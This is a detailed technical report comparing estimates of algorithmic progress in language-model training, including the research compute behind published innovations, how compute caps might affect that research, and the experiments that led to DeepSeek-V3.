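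They then related capability to training compute F by

capability = k · ln F + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they used three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models within a family share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

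Small errors in k change the estimate a lot because k is in the denominator of an exponent. The first Llama family alone gives a yearly gain of 5, Llama 2 gives 4, and Llama 3.1 gives 20. With statistical uncertainty included, the range is 1 to 50.

The study assumes that k stays the same as algorithms improve, which makes every gain scale-invariant. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that progress could be faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21, but they had too little data to test this. Taken at face value, the drop in k from 0.20 for Llama 2 to 0.12 for Llama 3.1 would mean that the newer recipe's advantage shrinks with compute instead. But each family has only four models, and the researchers couldn't explain the low value for Llama 3.1, so this is hardly evidence of a trend.

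A simpler approach picks a level of capability and tracks how much less compute later models need to reach it. Epoch AI lists an estimate of this kind from December 2025 by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with a median of 16-fold a year. His overall guess is 20-fold, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200. This approach measures how quickly it gets easier to match what another developer has already achieved. A follower may train on the output of the leader's model, and the usual count of the follower's compute excludes the compute the leader used. The compute needed to catch up can therefore fall faster than the frontier advances.

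This approach often has to rely on a few models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. If efficiency kept improving fivefold every month, it would increase by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million, in a year.

The estimated rate of progress also depends on the accuracy level chosen. In *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022), the halving time for image classifiers was 7.7 months at 60 percent accuracy, 5.4 months at 84 percent and 0.7 months at 88 percent. Gains that grow with scale would produce this pattern, since higher accuracy generally takes more compute. But only recent models had come close to 88 percent, and a short record can produce an extreme rate by chance.

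In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho, the first author of both studies, gives his best guess that training efficiency improves tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50. Unlike the older estimates, this is meant to cover all training, including the stages after pretraining. He has doubts about what the figure represents. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so tenfold yearly progress would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient than GPT-2's. It is hard to believe that changes in architecture alone could account for that.

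In January 2025, Amodei guessed that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that he counted some progress twice. If a company buys more chips, the share of chip capacity it can use may fall from 60 to 40 percent until engineers restore it. Treating that recovery as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, while also counting all the new chips as growth in compute, would count the same improvement twice.

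### When better methods and bigger budgets go together

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, identified a different problem with the 2024 estimate. Outsiders can't observe all the differences in quality between laboratories' methods, and a laboratory may choose its compute budget according to how good its methods are.

If laboratories with better methods also train larger models than their rivals at the same date, the statistical fit attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute and underestimates algorithmic progress. If they use their methods to save compute instead, the fit overestimates progress. Epoch AI accepts that the bias could be large in either direction, and says that true progress might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate.

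A laboratory with a scale-dependent method has a reason to behave as Whitfill describes, because its steeper curve makes extra compute worth more. Better data on each laboratory's methods would reduce the bias, but the rate would still vary with the budget.

A later estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, which Epoch AI also lists, is threefold a year, with a confidence interval of 2 to 40.

### Rebuilding the total from separate gains

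Gundlach and colleagues avoid these statistical problems by combining the gains from specific innovations. For a notable 2023 model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimate a 352-fold gain from replacing the LSTM with a Transformer sized by Kaplan's rule. Switching to the Chinchilla rule multiplies that by 3.7. Mixture of experts, which they count as 2-fold, and small changes to the Transformer together provide the remaining 2.6-fold gain. Multiplying these gains gives a total of about 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023.

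The two scale-dependent changes make up 88 percent of this total on a logarithmic scale, the usual way to divide gains that multiply. The refitted Chinchilla constants would lower the correction's gain from 3.7 to 2.4 without changing the total. Gundlach and colleagues compared their Historical Transformer directly with the LSTM and used the Chinchilla formula only to split the resulting gain between the architecture and the correction, so a smaller gain from the correction leaves a larger one for the architecture.

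The first version of the study gave a total of 6,930, about a third of the 22,000 to be explained. The revised total is less than a sixth of the 22,000, and about one twenty-eighth of the 93,000 that the eight-month trend implies for the full eleven years. Data, which the reconstruction leaves out, could account for some of the difference.

Multiplying the gains also doesn't account for the curves' different slopes. By their figure, mixture of experts halves the compute that a Transformer needs. The LSTM's curve is flatter, so an LSTM would need 2.6 times the compute to achieve the same improvement in loss. The table avoids this problem by combining the fitted curves directly, still counting mixture of experts as a factor of 2. It gives the total gain under both conventions, first with the LSTM at the stated budget and then with the newer model at that budget.

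| Budget (FLOP) | Total gain, LSTM at this budget | Total gain, newer model at this budget | Gain per year, 2012–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 14 | 40 | 1.3–1.4 |
| 10^18 | 52 | 240 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 10^20 | 190 | 1,400 | 1.6–1.9 |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 730 | 9,400 | 1.8–2.3 |

The published 3,360 lies between the two figures in the bottom row. Those two totals differ 13-fold, but the yearly rates over eleven years are much closer. Only the top row is within the range of the experiments, and even its figure for mixture of experts is doubtful, because the method is poorly suited to very small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate the total at under 100 for small runs and about 20 for 10^16 FLOP.

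### Progress at a fixed amount of compute

Each row of the table shows what a developer would have gained by adopting new methods without increasing its compute budget. Forethought makes a similar comparison using the first version of the study. Efficiency relative to the LSTM improved 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 if compute grew as it actually did, and 155-fold if compute stayed at 10^18 FLOP. The corresponding halving times are about 7 and 13 months.

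Forethought notes that the 7-month halving time is close to the 8 months estimated by Ho and colleagues, but the match depends on the starting year. The calculation spreads the whole 21,400-fold gain over the LSTM across the eight years after 2017. An ordinary LSTM was already available in 2012, and the study counts no improvement to it before the Transformer. Spreading the gain over 2012 to 2025 instead lengthens the halving time to almost 11 months.

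Even the 13-month halving time mostly reflects one change, the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer. The Chinchilla correction adds very little at 10^18 FLOP. If all the changes other than the Transformer together give about a 2.6-fold efficiency gain over eight years, the halving time without the Transformer is nearly six years.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reaches a similar conclusion. Its author guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of ten since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. As a check, the author considers nanochat, a small public program that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, a 600-fold reduction. The author suggests that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor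 of 6, software better suited to the hardware for 2.5, better data for 8 and better learning algorithms for 5. Only the last two reduce the FLOP required, by 40-fold together or 1.7-fold a year. The author chose this rough division to check whether the explanation is plausible, but the 5-fold gain from learning algorithms, spread over seven years, is close to the yearly rate for model recipes in the September 2026 experiment.

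Epoch AI gives an example that suggests faster progress. The model gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2- to 5-fold a year. Better data and post-training, which the rates in the table exclude, may explain why this estimate is higher.

The rate of algorithmic progress at fixed compute matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. Forethought discusses a proposal to cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also restrict research, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that decline came from using known methods in ever larger runs, a cap would hold back capabilities for longer than the proposal assumes. But the estimates based on loss don't settle whether it would, because a developer under a cap could still improve data and reinforcement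 learning.

### Why the reference algorithm matters

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of modern Transformers with mixture of experts, all built with the same recipe but each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by 63 percent a year, while their gain over dense Transformers stays at a factor of 2.

Compute for notable models grows about 4.2-fold a year in the paper's data, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM rises as a power of compute. With the exponents from the latest version, growth in compute alone raises the advantage by 49 percent a year if the LSTM's budget grows at that rate, or by 75 percent if the Transformer's does. Against Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule, the growth rate itself varies with compute, from almost zero near 10^19 FLOP to a doubling every year above about 10^23 FLOP.

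None of these figures is wrong. The comparison with LSTMs shows how much worse off developers would be if nobody had invented the Transformer. The relevant baseline for predicting next year's models is the best method in use now.

### How much the rebuilt total could change

The total for 2023 depends on extrapolating both curves over five or more orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two exponents 25 percent larger or smaller.

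The result depends on which point of the curve stays fixed as its slope changes. If the LSTM's loss at 10^16 FLOP stays at its measured value, the total ranges from 485 to 35,860, or from 1.8- to 2.6-fold a year. If the power law's coefficient stays fixed instead, the total ranges from 17 to 2.16 million. The second method holds the curve fixed at 1 FLOP, sixteen orders of magnitude below the data. This changes the LSTM's reducible loss at 10^16 FLOP by more than a fifth, which contradicts the researchers' measurement, so the narrower range is more informative.

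The 25 percent change is a scenario, not a confidence interval. The statistical error in each exponent is at most 0.001, far smaller than the tested change of 0.0065, but it excludes tuning mistakes and differences between datasets. Changing the gap by only about 8 percent would be enough to produce the revision of the total from 6,930 to 3,360. In every scenario, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for most of the total. Varying the assumed irreducible loss between 1.6 and 2.2 had much less effect than changing the slopes.

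The total leaves out factors that may matter as much. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on data. They cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which the best dataset gave a tenfold gain, although most common web datasets were within a factor of three of each other. They also exclude reasoning models, which came after the period they studied, and tokenizers, for which they found one estimate that a poor choice raises training costs by 68 percent. Ho and colleagues' loss-based estimate includes better data but can't separate it from better algorithms, so the two totals would measure different things even if they agreed.

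The table lists the main estimates and the conditions attached to each. Where a source gives only a total, the yearly rate is calculated from it.

| Estimate | Period | Compute level | Reference | What it counts | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2012–2023 | All budgets, assumed alike | Earlier language models | Pretraining methods and data, by loss | 2.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Frontier models up to 2025 | All budgets, assumed alike | Earlier frontier models | Mostly pretraining, by benchmarks | 6 (1–50) |
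| Scher, MIRI | Up to 2025 | Set by the chosen capability level | Earlier models at the same level | Mostly pretraining, by catching up | 16; overall guess 20 (2–200) |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker | Up to 2025 | None stated | Earlier models | Mostly pretraining | 3 (2–40) |
| Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's newsletter | Recent years | None stated | Earlier models | All training, including data | 10 (2–50) |
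| Amodei's guess | January 2025 | None stated | Earlier methods | Algorithms and possibly hardware efficiency | 4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, latest version | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | LSTM | Architecture, budget allocation, small changes | 2.1 (3,360 in total) |
| Gundlach and colleagues, first version | 2012–2023 | 2023 budget | LSTM | The same | 2.2 (6,930 in total) |
| First version, in Forethought's comparison | 2017–2025 | Rising to 2 × 10^23 FLOP | LSTM | The same | 3.5 (21,400 in total) |
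| First version, in Forethought's comparison | 2017–2025 | Fixed at 10^18 FLOP | LSTM | The same | 1.9 (155 in total) |
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 2018–2026 | None stated | Well-tuned Transformer | Learning algorithms only | About 1.3 |
| September 2026 experiment | 2019–2025 | Up to 10^19 FLOP | GPT-2 recipe and OpenWebText | Model recipes and web data, by benchmarks | 1.57 |

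## The compute used to find 36 published innovations

While the estimates in the last section measure how much compute better methods saved, Barnett added up how much compute researchers used to find 36 published innovations in pretraining. He concluded that a researcher limited to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, could have developed about half of them. He presented the study at a 2025 workshop as initial work, and it covers only published experiments on methods that succeeded.

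### How the catalogue works

Barnett started with two models whose developers described their training in detail, DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3. Both build on earlier models, so he also reviewed DeepSeek-V2, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2. He catalogued an innovation if one of these five models used it, or if the developers cited it as the inspiration for something they used.

For each innovation, he estimated the compute used for every model in the paper that introduced it and added up the results. The Transformer's total therefore includes the variants that Vaswani and colleagues trained for comparison, as well as their two main models.

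He separately recorded hardware capacity, the number of operations per second that all the researchers' chips could perform together. It is measured in TFLOP/s, or trillions of FLOP per second, and one H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, provides about 1,000. A small group can reach a large total of FLOP by running a few chips for a long time. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of their top speed would perform about 10^23 FLOP in a year, nearly enough for the whole Chinchilla scaling study. But a group with only those eight chips could never test whether a method for coordinating a thousand chips works, even if the test takes only minutes.

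| Innovation | Year | What it does | Total compute (FLOP) | Hardware capacity (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | Updates the parameters during training | 1.8 × 10^19 | 329 |
| Transformer | 2017 | Replaces recurrence with attention | 4.0 × 10^19 | 85 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | Speeds up attention on a GPU | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| Grouped-query attention | 2023 | Saves memory when a model generates text | 1.9 × 10^21 | 2,200 |
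| Line-level deduplication | 2019 | Removes repeated lines from web text | 2.8 × 10^21 | 2,000 |
| Tensor parallelism | 2019 | Splits each layer's calculations among chips | 7.0 × 10^22 | 64,000 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws | 2022 | Divide compute between model size and text | 1.05 × 10^23 | unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (Meta) | 2024 | Trains a model to predict several tokens ahead | 3.9 × 10^23 | unknown |

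Hardware figures are missing for 13 of the 36 innovations, including eight of the ten that used the most FLOP.

### Many chips, almost no FLOP

Nine innovations used so little compute that Barnett lists their FLOP as negligible. Eight of these produce exactly the same mathematical result as an older method, only faster or with less memory. A model that uses one of them will therefore learn as well as before, so researchers can test the method by measuring its speed over a few training steps. The ninth is SentencePiece, a program that splits text into tokens.

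Most of the eight are ways of dividing a training run among chips. In the simplest arrangement, every chip holds a full copy of the model and of the optimizer's records. ZeRO gives each chip only a share of these, and the chips exchange them as needed. Its developers had 50,000 TFLOP/s, equivalent to about fifty H100s. PTD-P, which combines three ways of dividing the work, was developed on the largest cluster, with about 1,500 A100s (an older Nvidia chip).

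Five more innovations leave the result unchanged, but their papers used substantial compute. The paper on tensor parallelism trained language models with billions of parameters, which accounts for its 7.0 × 10^22 FLOP. By Barnett's own reasoning, checking the method itself would have needed very little compute. The totals therefore measure the compute researchers used, which can be far more than they needed.

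Whether these methods belong in a count of algorithmic progress is debatable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that much of this work only keeps utilization from falling as clusters grow. A researcher under a strict compute limit would also have little use for a way to coordinate 1,500 chips.

### Research compute is growing

Among the 27 innovations that used more than negligible FLOP, the total used per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95 percent confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware capacity rose 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). The performance a dollar buys improves only about 1.3-fold a year, so researchers also nearly doubled their spending each year.

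The upward trend in compute could mean that the remaining ideas take more compute to find, or that researchers use whatever chips they have. Barnett finds that papers that used more hardware also used more FLOP, and thinks the growth in hardware explains at least part of the trend.

The way Barnett selected innovations may also have steepened the trend. He chose models from Meta and DeepSeek, and he notes that developers tend to cite their own organization's work. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 came from these two companies, five of them from DeepSeek. The recent part of the catalogue is therefore mostly research from large laboratories, while the earlier part includes more work from universities and other companies. This difference would make the compute totals rise over time even if a typical new idea needed no more compute than before.

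If the trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will use 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of 1,000 H100s. Barnett expects that limiting compute to these levels could slow progress, although they would be 10 to 100 times below what developers used to train frontier models in 2025. The 10^24 figure is uncertain, since the two ends of the trend's confidence interval differ elevenfold over four years. But it doesn't look too high, because the median for 2024 innovations is already about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, and reaching 10^24 by 2028 would take growth of only 1.7-fold a year.

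### What a compute limit would have blocked

Barnett uses the catalogue to ask what would have happened if governments had limited researchers' compute. He counts how many innovations fall below a given limit, and finds that a limit at either GPT-2's training compute or eight H100s would have ruled out about half. He concludes that such limits alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival countries.

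GPT-2's training compute was on the order of 10^21 FLOP, and 18 of the 36 innovations used less than 10^21. But nine of those 18 are the ones with negligible FLOP. If we exclude SentencePiece and every method that only computes the same result more efficiently, 22 innovations remain, and only six of them used less than 10^21 FLOP. The latest of the six is rotary position encoding, from February 2021. The 15 of the 22 that came later all used more, and only two used less than 2 × 10^21. A limit at GPT-2's compute therefore looks much stricter for recent work than it does across all 36, unless the researchers could have used less compute.

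The figure for eight H100s depends on how we treat the missing data. Of the 23 innovations with known hardware, 14 fit within the limit. If the limit had also blocked every innovation with unknown hardware except SentencePiece, 15 of the 36 would have remained, or 42 percent. Eight H100s are still a capable machine. *Notes* describes a public program that uses eight of them to train the smallest GPT-2, with about 124 million parameters, in about three minutes. At 40 percent of top speed, eight H100s could repeat all the Transformer paper's experiments in three and a half hours and those of the median innovation (2.8 × 10^21 FLOP) in ten days, but Meta's work on multi-token prediction would take almost four years.

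It also matters whether a government limits total research compute or the size of any single run. The catalogue adds up all the runs in a paper, so it fits a limit on the total better. The Chinchilla study trained over 400 models, averaging about 2.6 × 10^20 FLOP each, well below the compute used to train GPT-2. Researchers could have done much of that study under a limit on single runs. Under a total budget of 10^21 FLOP a month, one of the examples Barnett gives, the whole study would have taken almost nine years.

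Even if the figure of half is accurate, losing that many innovations could be a major setback. If each innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor and all of them together give a hundredfold gain, half of them would give only a tenfold gain. The losses could also compound, because later ideas build on earlier ones, as FlashAttention and grouped-query attention build on attention.

### Failed experiments, validation and unequal gains

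Papers rarely report failed experiments, and Barnett doesn't count the earlier work that an idea builds on or most of the later work that tests it at larger scale. He therefore regards each of his totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. They could have needed less than the total, because researchers short of compute would run smaller experiments and stop the unpromising ones sooner. They might also look for different ideas.

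If the true totals were all ten times higher, the share of innovations under 10^21 FLOP would fall from 50 to 39 percent. If researchers could have managed with a tenth of the reported compute, the share would rise to 67 percent. In either case, a limit would still block some innovations and leave many others unaffected.

The catalogue includes only one case of validation. In 2022, researchers used 6.6 × 10^22 FLOP to train models to fill in a missing passage in the middle of a text. Two years later, DeepSeek used 8.6 × 10^22 FLOP to test the idea again for its own models. If validating other methods also took about as much compute as introducing them, the totals would roughly double, which would matter little on this scale. But one case isn't enough to show whether that is typical, and companies that publish nothing may validate their methods in far larger runs.

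Counting every innovation equally is a bigger problem. *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, which summarizes the first version of the study by Gundlach and colleagues, attributes 91 percent of the efficiency gains they measured to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, at a compute budget of 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Finding the Transformer took far less compute than a GPT-2 limit would allow, while finding the Chinchilla correction took far more. But Porian and colleagues showed that researchers could have found the Chinchilla correction with much less compute, so a limit on research compute need not have blocked either of the two largest gains.

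That makes the limit look weaker than Barnett's count does, at least for finding methods. The limit would still have reduced what developers gained from those methods, because both gains grow with scale. And if one discovery accounts for most of the progress, the compute used to find the other 35 is a poor predictor of how much compute the next such discovery will need.

### Did the largest advances come from small experiments?

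In his May 2025 essay for Epoch AI, Josephson argued that the largest advances "needed to have large amounts of compute to develop and validate". He was asking whether AI systems could set off a software intelligence explosion, in which they improve AI algorithms faster and faster without additional chips. If the most valuable methods can be validated only in large runs, a fixed supply of chips would hold this process back.

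In an online discussion of the essay, one critic called the claim false. The three largest advances named in the essay are the Transformer, mixture of experts and multi-query attention, and the critic said all three first appeared in papers whose final runs used only about 10^19 FLOP. A single H100 could complete such a run in about seven hours, and the first promising results probably came from even smaller runs. The critic also thought the essay addressed the wrong question, because small experiments are useful as long as researchers can tell from them which methods will work in large runs, even if those methods don't work equally well at every scale.

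The numbers behind the essay support the critic on the Transformer. *LLM-e Guess* (Foley, Guo and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study by Sanderson and colleagues, took its estimate of the Transformer's gain from the original translation experiments. The essay's 10- to 50-fold gain "at large scale" had therefore already appeared in runs that took days on a single machine.

Multi-query attention also showed its main benefit early. According to the revised version of the study, the 2019 paper that introduced the method cut the time a translation model needed to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Josephson had described the benefit at small scale as minimal. Researchers can predict the memory saving without any experiment, since the stored keys and values shrink by a factor equal to the number of parallel sets of queries. But they need to train models to find out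 how much the method reduces quality. The loss was slight in the 2019 experiments, which didn't guarantee that it would stay slight in much larger models.

Barnett's data can confirm the critic's figure only for the Transformer, because the catalogue contains later variants of mixture of experts and multi-query attention but not the original papers. Grouped-query attention, in which each group of queries shares its keys and values, used 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP. DeepSeek's versions of mixture of experts and of memory-saving attention each used over 10^23 FLOP. These totals are roughly 50 to 4,000 times the Transformer paper's, so Josephson has a point if "develop" means turning an idea into the version companies use in their models.

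The critic accepted that the modern versions probably came from larger experiments, but doubted that such experiments were necessary and was unsure how much the modern versions add to the originals. The formula from Tian and colleagues suggests that, for mixture of experts, the newer, smaller experts add much less than the original switch to a sparse model.

### Choosing among promising ideas

All 36 innovations made it into a large model, so the catalogue doesn't show how many other methods looked just as good in small experiments and then disappointed at larger scale. *Mixture of Experts* (2025) claims that most changes to the Transformer's architecture lose their effect as models grow, because a large enough network can learn what the change was meant to build in. It treats mixture of experts as a rare exception.

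A laboratory may find a good method with little compute but need a lot to distinguish it from bad ones. Suppose it tries 1,000 ideas at 10^18 FLOP each, finds that 100 look promising, and retests those at 10^21 FLOP each. The first round uses 10^21 FLOP in total and the second 10^23. If five methods survive, the papers about them might report only the second-round runs of those five, about 5 × 10^21 FLOP, or a twentieth of what the laboratory used. If small runs predicted the results of larger ones well enough, the laboratory could skip most of the second round.

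Such predictions are possible for a single recipe. The team behind Marin, an open project for building language models, published a forecast loss of 2.252 before training a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, and the model did slightly better (Liang, 2026, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*). Because the team published the forecast first, it could not adjust the formula to fit the result. But choosing between two recipes is harder, because the difference between them may be smaller than the error in either forecast.

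Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from history that large experiments can't be essential to algorithmic progress. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If progress depended on such experiments, it should have slowed, and it apparently didn't. Josephson replied that "small" experiments have become enormous. A test on dozens or hundreds of H100s is small next to the training of GPT-4, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier.

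Both observations fit Barnett's trend. The compute behind a typical innovation grew 2.53-fold a year, or more than 600-fold between 2017 and 2024. But the compute of notable models grew faster, about 4.2-fold a year in the data used by Gundlach and colleagues, so a typical innovation used a shrinking fraction of the compute of a large training run. Researchers apparently didn't need to keep pace with the frontier, although they may have needed some growth in compute.

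The premise that progress did not slow is the weaker part of the historical argument. The Transformer's gain over older models grows with the size of training runs, so new ideas could have become rarer over those ten years without most estimates showing it.

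## Research compute behind DeepSeek's efficiency innovations

Five of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue came from DeepSeek, which used all five in DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. V3 attracted attention because it performed about as well as leading models after an unusually cheap final training run. DeepSeek has published enough about that run and the experiments before it for outsiders to compare the two.

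### Which cost each innovation cuts

When a Transformer generates text, it stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Multi-head latent attention shrinks this store. For each token, the model compresses the list of numbers h that enters the layer into a much shorter list c, stores c, and rebuilds the keys k and values v from it:

c = W₁h, k = W₂c, v = W₃c

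Here W₁, W₂ and W₃ are tables of learned weights. With the dimensions given in the V3 technical report (DeepSeek, 2024), ordinary attention would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 stores 576, including 64 that carry the token's position. For a text of 128,000 tokens, at two bytes per number, the total storage across all layers falls from about 510 gigabytes to 9. This helps people who run the finished model but does little to reduce training compute, so measures of compute-equivalent gain barely capture it.

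DeepSeekMoE, DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts, lowers the compute needed to reach a given loss, in both training and use. It combines small experts with a few shared ones, so that the others don't all have to learn the same common knowledge. In *DeepSeekMoE*, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) switched off the shared expert in a small trained model and let each token use one more ordinary expert instead, and the loss rose from 1.808 to 2.414.

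DeepSeek balances the load across experts without the usual auxiliary loss, a penalty for uneven use that competes with the goal of predicting text. It gives each expert a bias, which the router adds to the expert's score when choosing experts. After each training step, the bias falls by 0.001 if the expert received too many tokens and rises by 0.001 if it received too few. The bias doesn't affect how much weight a chosen expert's output receives. V3 keeps only a tiny penalty against extreme imbalance within a single text.

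With multi-token prediction, an extra layer learns to predict the token after next, which gives the model more to learn from the same text. DeepSeek can remove this layer after training, so that running the model takes no extra compute, or keep it to draft upcoming tokens and generate text faster.

Two further changes reduced the time per FLOP rather than the number of FLOP. DeepSeek did most of V3's multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones, which in theory doubles a chip's speed. It also had chips calculate while they exchanged data. Otherwise, sending tokens between experts on different machines would have added about as much time as the calculations took.

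### What the published cost covers

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market. Pretraining took 2.664 million GPU-hours, teaching the model to handle longer texts took 119,000, and post-training took 5,000. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million hours would cost $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that this figure covers only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments".

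Pretraining V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. The compute used in other experiments can be roughly converted into GPU-hours at this rate.

Josephson compares V3's GPU hours with the 30.84 million H100 hours Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, about eleven times as many. Llama is a dense model with about eleven times V3's active parameters, which suggests that sparsity accounts for most of the difference.

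### From small tests to the final run

DeepSeek tested most of these ideas at two or three sizes before using them in V3. The table gives the compute of one run at each size, calculated with the rule of six. For the 8-bit tests, it assumes the same number of active parameters as in the other tests of similar size.

| Method tested | Total parameters (active) | Tokens | FLOP per run |
|---|---|---|---|
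| DeepSeekMoE | 2 billion (0.3 billion) | 100 billion | 2 × 10^20 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 16 billion (2.8 billion) | 2 trillion | 3.4 × 10^22 |
| DeepSeekMoE | 145 billion (22 billion) | 245 billion | 3.3 × 10^22 |
| Load balancing | 16 billion (2.4 billion) | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| Load balancing | 229 billion (21 billion) | 578 billion | 7.2 × 10^22 |
| Multi-token prediction | 16 billion (2.4 billion) | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 |
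| Multi-token prediction | 229 billion (21 billion) | 540 billion | 6.8 × 10^22 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 16 billion | 1.33 trillion | 1.9 × 10^22 |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 230 billion | 0.9 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| Final run of V3 | 671 billion (37 billion) | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek tested latent attention at large scale in DeepSeek-V2, an earlier released model with 236 billion parameters, 21 billion of them active. Load balancing also had an earlier round of small tests, which Barnett estimates used 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP in total.

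DeepSeek's largest test used about a thirtieth of the compute of V3's final training run. The big test models used less compute mostly because they trained on less text. They had a third of V3's parameters but trained on only 4 to 6 percent as many tokens. These tests can reveal problems that come with model size, such as uneven routing among many experts, but are less suited to finding problems that appear late in training.

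DeepSeekMoE's advantage was already visible in the smallest models tested. With 2 billion parameters, it matched a version of GShard, an older mixture-of-experts design, that had experts 1.5 times as large and used 35 percent more compute per token. Its loss was 3.2 percent lower than that of a GShard model of equal size. In the 145-billion-parameter test, its loss was 4.3 percent lower, although it was also 6 percent larger than the GShard model. The advantage may therefore grow with scale, but a researcher who could train only the smallest models would still have chosen the better design.

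The comparison with dense models supports the same conclusion. The 16-billion-parameter model performed about as well as a dense model trained on the same text while using 40 percent of the compute. The 145-billion-parameter model used 28.5 percent of its dense counterpart's compute, and a version with half as many active experts used 18.2 percent and still had a lower loss than the dense model. On MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, the sparse models did worse than the dense ones at both sizes. Dai and colleagues attribute the sparse models' weakness on multiple-choice tests to having too few attention parameters.

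The researchers also changed some details in the larger runs. At 16 billion parameters, they found that the experts in the first layer were especially slow to reach an even load, so they made that layer dense.

Multi-token prediction would have failed a test based on loss alone. It left the loss on the Pile unchanged in the smaller model and lowered it by less than 0.2 percent in the larger one. But it raised eight of nine benchmark scores at each size, and the average across all nine rose by 2.6 points in the smaller model and 1.8 in the larger. Some of this could be noise, since DeepSeek reports only one run per configuration. The small models scored only 21 to 27 percent on HumanEval, a programming test, and a much smaller model would probably have solved too few problems to reveal a difference. The method therefore needed a capable model for its first convincing test, even if its gain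 doesn't grow with scale.

Small runs were also enough to find out why the load-balancing method works. In models with 1 billion parameters, the loss was 2.258 with a penalty applied to each text, and 2.253 with either the bias method or a penalty applied to the whole batch. In models with 3 billion parameters, the bias method and the whole-batch penalty again lowered the loss by 0.005. The benefit therefore seems to come from letting individual texts use the experts unevenly, and the bias is just one way to allow that.

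In one failed experiment with 8-bit arithmetic, DeepSeek used a coarser way of rounding the gradients, and the loss of a 16-billion-parameter model diverged during a run of about 300 billion tokens. That run took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, more than a hundred times the compute of all the experiments in the original Transformer paper. Other problems took much less compute to find. DeepSeek only had to multiply two random matrices to discover that the H800's 8-bit sums could be off by nearly 2 percent.

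### Adding up the research

The next table compares Barnett's counts for the five DeepSeek innovations with V3's final run. The fifth is DeepSeek's test of fill-in-the-middle training, an idea from other researchers. The GPU-hours are calculated at V3's training speed, so they are probably too low for experiments that used 16-bit arithmetic or older chips.

| Innovation | Published experiments (FLOP) | Share of V3's final run | GPU-hours at V3's rate |
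|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeekMoE | 1.19 × 10^23 | 3.6% | 96,000 |
| Latent attention | 1.56 × 10^23 | 4.7% | 126,000 |
| Multi-token prediction | 1.74 × 10^23 | 5.3% | 141,000 |
| Load balancing | 2.8 × 10^21 | 0.1% | 2,200 |
| Fill-in-the-middle test | 8.6 × 10^22 | 2.6% | 70,000 |
| Total | 5.4 × 10^23 | 16% | 436,000 |

The published experiments therefore used about a sixth as much compute as the final run. At $2 per GPU-hour, they would have cost about $900,000.

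This total leaves out some published work. Barnett's figure for load balancing covers only the paper that introduced the method, and his catalogue doesn't include DeepSeek's own 8-bit tests. The larger tests of these two methods add roughly 3.6 to 4.5 × 10^23 FLOP, depending on how many baseline runs they shared. With them, the published research used between a quarter and a third as much compute as the final run.

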